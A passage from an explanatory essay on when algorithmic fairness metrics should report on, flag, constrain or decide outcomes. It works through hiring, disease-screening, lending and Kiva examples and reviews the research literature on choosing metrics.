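Answering in two steps helped in the first two rows, and whether the first decision was right made little difference. In the last two rows, it made a large difference. Luna decided that group membership was relevant in 97% of the affirmative-action questions, although it was relevant in only half. The published scores imply that Luna then favoured a group in 86% of the questions where it should have treated the groups alike, up from about 56% when it answered directly.

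A conditional rule can work much better than a simple one if the model applies the condition correctly, and worse if it doesn't. Splitting the decision into two steps lets developers see which one went wrong. But "correctly" here means in agreement with the benchmark. In the benchmark, special efforts to recruit Black Americans are correct for university teachers, among whom they are underrepresented, but not for sewing machine operators, among whom they aren't. Someone who opposes all affirmative action would consider group membership irrelevant to all of these questions and would mark the answers differently.

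## How to decide whether a metric should govern a decision

Someone who has to approve a hiring model next week can't wait for philosophers to agree about fairness. But their disputes do suggest what that person should find out, and in what order:

1. Should this decision rest on a prediction at all, given the alternatives?
2. What benefit or burden does it hand out, and does its value depend on the true outcome?
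3. Why do the groups differ?
4. Which moral principle applies?
5. Does the metric track that principle, given the data available?
6. What would enforcing the metric do to the members of each group?
7. Who can contest the result?
8. What finding would lead the institution to drop the metric?

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, a court that stops detaining people for minor offences no longer has to choose between error rates in those cases. The last question is the easiest to skip, but an institution that answers it in advance will find it harder to keep a metric just because the results look good.

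Answering the first question requires comparing the model with what would happen without it. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that identifies HIV patients at risk of dropping out of care so that a clinic can offer them extra support. Among the patients the model did not pick, 8.9% of men and 5.7% of women dropped out. Under rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgement, the figures were 10% and 6.4%. The model did better for both sexes, and the gap shrank from 3.6 to 3.2 percentage points, although the ratio stayed at about 1.56. An audit of the model alone would have shown the disparity but not the improvement over the rules.

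### What each role requires

The stronger a metric's role, the more of these questions someone has to answer well.

| Role | What whoever adopts it should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Report | The counts are accurate, and readers can see the group sizes, the missing data and other relevant metrics |
| Alarm | A gap makes a problem more likely, and someone has the time and authority to investigate |
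| Constraint | There are good answers to all eight questions, and enforcement helps the intended people at an acceptable cost to others |
| Decision rule | All of the above, and nothing outside the formula could reasonably change the decision |

Reporting a metric can be useful even when no metric should govern the decision. Counts of stop-and-frisk searches helped campaigners, for example, although no formula should have chosen whom to stop. But publishing every metric doesn't avoid the choice among them. Someone still has to decide whether the results are acceptable, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out in *Measuring the right thing*.

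Before adopting a fairness constraint, an institution should consider its drawbacks and whom it would help. Gupta and colleagues found that loan policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity were often far from the best when judged by the value of the decisions to lenders and borrowers.

There are few good cases for using a fairness metric as a decision rule. One is breaking a tie between two models that serve every group equally well in all other respects, by choosing the one with the smaller gap on that metric.

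### Interview selection

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and can interview 200 applicants. A model selects 140 men (23%) and 60 women (15%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.64.

Using a model to choose whom to interview is reasonable here, because the employer has to choose somehow and an interview can reveal that a candidate is unsuitable. But interviews can't correct the mistake of rejecting a suitable candidate, since nobody meets the people the model rejects. The employer should therefore compare the model with recruiters who read CVs, or with a short work test. Closing the gap between men and women would not hurt the women who gain interviews, since an interview benefits almost anyone with a realistic chance of the job, but each extra woman would displace a man.

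The low ratio is a good reason to investigate. Ferrara proposes a test that checks whether group membership still affects the ranking of people with the same task-relevant features. The test doesn't require access to the model's workings, but its result depends on which features count as relevant. Suppose the employer finds that the model gives people lower scores for career breaks, which more of the women than the men have had, and that the employer's records show no link between breaks and performance. A test that treated career breaks as relevant could have missed this problem.

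The penalty violates formal equality of opportunity because it has nothing to do with merit. After the employer removes the penalty, the model selects 125 men and 75 women, and the ratio rises to 0.90.

A constraint of exactly 1.0 would move five more interviews, leaving 120 for men and 80 for women. Little would be lost, but the reason for the change is now weaker. Equal selection rates correspond to formal equality only if equal shares of the men and women are qualified, and the employer doesn't know whether they are. It could learn more by giving 20 interviews in each hiring round to people chosen at random from those the model rejected. After ten rounds it would have 200 such interviews, enough for a rough estimate of how many qualified men and women the model rejects.

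Rejected applicants should be able to learn the main reason for their rejection and ask a person to review it, since they may know about errors that the employer can't see. The employer could also commit to dropping any constraint on the ratio if the random interviews show that the model already finds qualified men and women equally often.

### Disease screening

Now suppose a hospital's model decides which of 10,000 patients to refer for a biopsy:

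| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Have the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Referred | 600 (12%) | 300 (6%) |
| Referred and ill | 180 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 75% |

The case for prediction is strong, because giving everyone a biopsy would mean 9,700 needless ones. The impact ratio of 0.5 is worse than the employer's, but it is a much weaker reason for concern because a biopsy helps only people who are ill, harms the rest, and the disease is twice as common in A. Equal referral rates would require 300 more referrals in B, where the model has missed only 25 ill people, so at least 275 of the extra biopsies would be needless.

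The true positive rate is more relevant because equally ill patients seem to have an equal claim to a diagnosis. If the model relies on a symptom that is less common in B, the gap comes from the model, and better information about B might close it.

But the hospital may not be able to detect the gap. To calculate a true positive rate, it has to know which unreferred patients were ill, and it usually finds out only if they see a doctor later. If doctors eventually diagnose all 20 of the missed patients in A but only 10 of the 25 in B, the recorded rate for B is 75 out of 85, or 88%, and the recorded gap almost disappears. Random checks work less well here than for the employer. Only about one in 190 of the unreferred patients in B is ill, so 1,000 extra biopsies would find about five ill patients.

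Even if the hospital can get good follow-up data, it shouldn't require equal detection rates, because it could meet that requirement by lowering A's rate to 75% and missing 30 more ill people. A minimum rate of 85% for every group, with a limit on needless biopsies, avoids this levelling down. Suppose a lower threshold for B finds 15 more ill people and causes 250 more needless biopsies. B's rate rises to 90%, with about 17 more needless biopsies for each extra diagnosis.

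Doctors should be able to refer a patient whom the model doesn't select, and patients should be able to ask for a referral. The hospital should drop the minimum if it finds that earlier diagnosis doesn't improve these patients' health.

The same metrics therefore deserve different roles in the two cases:

| | Interview selection | Disease screening |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Alarm, and a constraint only with further evidence or a different principle | Report |
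| True positive rate | Alarm, if the employer interviews some rejected applicants | Alarm, and a minimum for each group if follow-up is good |

### Where people can still disagree

Two doctors could accept every figure in the screening case and still disagree about the lower threshold for B. One thinks that whether a given risk justifies a biopsy shouldn't depend on the patient's group, and objects that the lower threshold would refer patients in B while refusing patients in A with the same risk. The other thinks it worse that an ill person in B is more likely to go undiagnosed than one in A. They disagree about the fourth question, and more data won't settle it. Both think equal referral rates would be a mistake.

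The employer faces a similar disagreement. Someone who believes in formal equality of opportunity would stop at 75 women, while someone who thinks the women had less chance to develop their skills might want 80 or more.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest a way to make progress on such disagreements. They distinguish the concept of fairness from narrower conceptions of it, and recommend choosing the conception that best serves the purpose of fairness in the setting before looking for a metric. In their insurance example, if health insurance aims to ensure treatment for everyone, sick and healthy people should pay the same premium. In car insurance, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so a young driver can fairly pay more than an older one.

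Asking what a decision is for is more informative than asking which metric seems fair, but people can disagree about purposes too. An employer may think hiring exists to find the best worker, while a government may also want it to spread opportunity. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp add that one conception of fairness may need several metrics.

### Diagrams that choose a metric

Some researchers have tried to make the choice easier with diagrams that lead from a few questions to a metric. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) has one of the most detailed. Its questions cover the legal claim, likely sources of bias, official standards and whether the recorded outcomes are reliable. The next question is whether precision matters more than recall, or roughly, whether it is more important for positive predictions to be right or for the model to find all the positives. At each point, the diagram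 marks some metrics as recommended, some as inadvisable and some as ruled out.

Saleiro and colleagues designed a simpler "fairness tree" after people who tested their software complained that it offered many metrics but no guidance. Its central question is whether the intervention helps or hurts people. If it helps, the tree leads to metrics for missed cases, and if it hurts, to metrics for false positives.

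Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, bases the choice of metric on John Rawls's theory of justice. Fair equality of opportunity takes priority where it is at stake, as in hiring. Elsewhere, the metric should measure the kind of mistake that matters most to the worst-off group.

The three approaches give different advice. The entries for the tree apply its central question to each case.

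| | Hiring | Diagnosis | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine learning fairness notions* | Equal true positive rates | Predictive parity | Equal true positive rates in one passage, predictive parity in another |
| Saleiro and colleagues | Missed cases | Missed cases, or false positives if treatment does harm | False positives, if default harms borrowers |
| Buijsman | A causal metric | Probably false negative rates | False positive rates |

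Some of these differences are reasonable. Precision matters more when a positive diagnosis leads to a drug with severe side effects, and recall matters more when it leads to a cheap blood test, so no single answer fits all diagnosis. On loans, the first answer rests on a judgement that refusing good borrowers matters most, and the second on the fact that lenders never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could accept both points and still not know which metric to use. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that its diagram can mislead people who follow it too rigidly, and that the question about precision and recall is often hard to answer.

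Buijsman uses a decision tree published by Ruf and Detyniecki in 2021 to show how easily good intentions can lead to the wrong metric. If a bank answers the first question by saying it wants to help a disadvantaged group, the tree leads it to demographic parity, which can leave members of that group with loans they can't repay. If the bank says it has no such policy and worries most about false positives, the tree leads it to equal false positive rates. The tree provides no reason to prefer either set of answers. Buijsman makes a similar objection to a method that scores systems on six moral principles and weights each principle by the probability that it is true, because nobody has a principled way to set the scores or weights.

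Buijsman's own recommendation for loans has a weakness too. In the earlier lending example, the false positive rate was 20% in both groups, yet the loans left borrowers in group B 160 units worse off in total. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that in such cases the lender could directly maximise the disadvantaged group's financial position. But then the estimate of welfare determines the decision, and the fairness metric adds little. They also acknowledge that Buijsman relies on Rawls's influence without defending the choice of Rawls's theory.

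Following a diagram sensibly can also lead to a metric that decision-makers can barely improve. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that chose 150 people, out of about 400,000, for support to keep them from reoffending. Since the support was meant to help, they measured missed cases as the share of unselected people who reoffended. This was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. With only 150 places, the choice of whom to support could hardly change these figures. The published numbers imply that the data included about 90,000 Black people. Even if all 150 places had gone to Black people who would otherwise have reoffended, their rate would have fallen only to about 5.5%. The metric depends mostly on how often each group reoffends, and very little on how the model chose the 150.

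### Checking the prediction first

These diagrams mostly start after someone has decided to use a model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) starts earlier, by asking whether a model is suitable at all. It argues that it is very hard to judge whether a model is fair if the model doesn't predict what its designers think it predicts.

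Their proposed protocol has five parts:

1. Describe the decision and what it is meant to achieve.
2. Check whether the recorded outcome measures what matters.
3. Check whether there are good reasons to link the inputs to that outcome.
4. Compare the people in the data with the people the model will assess.
5. Weigh these concerns against others, such as efficiency.

To help with the second part, they suggest imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. Someone who screens calls to a child-welfare hotline might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records don't measure this. They show whether someone reported the family again, but people report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at the same level of risk. They also show whether officials removed a child from home, but only for families that officials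 investigated. An investigation can also change the outcome if it leads to help for the family.

The fourth part matters for fairness metrics too. Coston and colleagues cite a study of consumer lending in which disparities among approved applicants notably understated those among all applicants. A lender that audits only its borrowers could therefore miss much of the disparity among applicants.

Coston and colleagues prefer open questions to a yes-or-no checklist, because a checklist can encourage people to assume they will deploy the system once they have ticked every box. But they call their protocol a skeleton and leave the detailed questions for later work with the people who would use them. The protocol covers the first and fifth questions of the procedure above well, but it doesn't help with choosing between moral principles or predicting what a constraint would do to each group.

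Official guidance has similar gaps. Canada made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for government agencies in 2019. The UK government, in its Data Ethics Framework, asked officials to assess their own projects for transparency, fairness and accountability, and to consider unintended effects and biased data. Coston and colleagues found the framework helpfully broad and specific, but noted that it did not address proxies for the outcomes people care about. The US guidelines on employee selection specify a formula and a threshold, but they cover only employment, and the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them.

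### Can a metric guide action?

Even a well-chosen metric may leave people unsure what to do. Sahlgren (2023), in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, outlines an account of when a metric guides action, based on a similar debate about principles of justice. Five of its seven requirements concern the metric:

- It tracks what makes a system fair or unfair.
- It gives identical verdicts on identical models.
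- It separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones and ranks them.
- It applies to a clear and sufficiently broad range of cases.
- Its prescriptions fit the facts.

The other two concern the user, who should know whether the underlying principle applies to them and have the skills and resources to use the metric correctly.

Most metrics on their own fail the first requirement, because the user has to decide which groups to compare. Many also fail the third. True positive rates of 75% in one group and 90% in another don't determine how large a gap the hospital should accept. If the hospital also wants to limit needless biopsies, it needs a rule for when the two aims conflict. Sahlgren suggests, for example, that one aim could always take priority.

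These requirements are good for a decision rule but too strict for an alarm. The hospital can investigate a gap without knowing whether the model is acceptable, as long as it has decided who will investigate. Meeting the third requirement isn't always an improvement, because a definite threshold, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, can still be arbitrary.

### How practitioners choose

In practice, few teams seem to ask questions like these. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 software practitioners across 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, and methods for checking fairness were inconsistent. Teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. A sample of 26 can't show how common these problems are. But confusing fairness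 with accuracy is risky, because a model with 90% accuracy overall could be right 95% of the time for four fifths of people and only 70% for the rest.

Research has not always helped practitioners choose a metric. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) notes that two earlier interview studies explored practitioners' views without connecting them to suitable metrics. The choice also involves people other than engineers. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), researchers interviewed 35 people connected with US financial services and asked lawyers how the doctrine of disparate impact shapes their organisation's tests.

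People affected by these systems may choose different metrics from experts. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could pick from eight metrics or define their own. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definition 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Many used different metrics for different features of the data, including ten who used three. AI experts, by contrast, often choose group metrics such as demographic parity, which are easier to implement and common in legal settings.

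The participants' choices are better evidence that people want a system to consider individual circumstances than that they prefer a particular formula. Participants didn't necessarily endorse everything counterfactual fairness requires, such as a causal model that the data can't fully confirm. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) points out that earlier tools for involving the public assumed that people understood the metrics, and that nobody had tested this.

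### Indicators at Kiva

Kiva, a US non-profit, runs a website where people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Its recommendation system affects which loans lenders see, and so which borrowers get money. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* describes three workshops held with nine Kiva employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees discussed how to select loans for a new lender's search results and for emails to existing lenders.

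Some of the Kiva employees' concerns suit an ordinary metric, such as whether loans from different countries get funded at similar rates, but many do not. One employee guessed that lenders favour borrowers whose photos show a large, clear, smiling face. Others worried that too little background would mislead lenders and too much would overwhelm them. Employees also disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. It could promote loans that are close to their deadline, or rotate loans as a farmers' market rotates its stalls, but one employee compared telling lenders what is fair to "playing God". Kiva could fund men's and women's loans at the same rate and still face all of these problems.

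The researchers proposed indicators for these concerns as well as for funding rates. The indicators include the emotion in borrowers' photos, how much information lenders see, the share of lenders who search for themselves rather than rely on recommendations, and how fair people think the system is. They are meant to start discussions. If loans with poor photos attract less money, staff who work with borrowers can explain why a good photo is hard to take, and staff who work with lenders can explain what lenders respond to. In the terms used here, the indicators are reports and possibly alarms. The researchers plan to put them on a dashboard, so there is no evidence yet about whether they improve decisions.

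Each workshop chose three indicators, but the employees struggled to combine them into an overall judgement because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. A popular choice was how many lenders return to lend again, which the employees argued helps borrowers by bringing in more money. That is plausible, but almost any lending platform would want this, and a borrower whose loan rarely appears might not put it in the top three. No borrowers, lenders or local lending partners took part. The researchers cite privacy, language and logistical difficulties, and relied on employees to speak for these groups.

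### What participation can settle

Participation can help justify a metric by supplying facts. Patients know what a needless biopsy is like, and applicants know why they took a career break. Participation can also reveal that a metric misses what people object to, as the Kiva workshops did. But agreement can't replace the other reasons a metric needs. If every patient in the hospital programme described earlier had approved of using cost to measure medical need, cost would still have been a poor measure.

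Participation is more closely connected to legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to decide and whether they decide in an acceptable way. In the screening case, a single threshold and an 85% minimum are both defensible, and the hospital has to choose one. If patients from both groups hear the figures and vote, those who are outvoted have a reason to accept the result that they would not have if a software vendor had chosen.

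One could argue that this reason is part of the justification, because people who have to live with a rule have a claim to help choose it. That is plausible when all the options are defensible, but much less so when some are not, since a majority could vote for a threshold that misses most of the ill people in a small group.

Participants also need some power over the outcome. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates about its fraud model, then ran the pilot despite the council's opposition. The Kiva researchers also warn that feedback can over-represent whoever is most vocal or has the most time. An institution that wants participation to be more than advice should decide beforehand which choices participants can overrule, including the choice to use a prediction at all.
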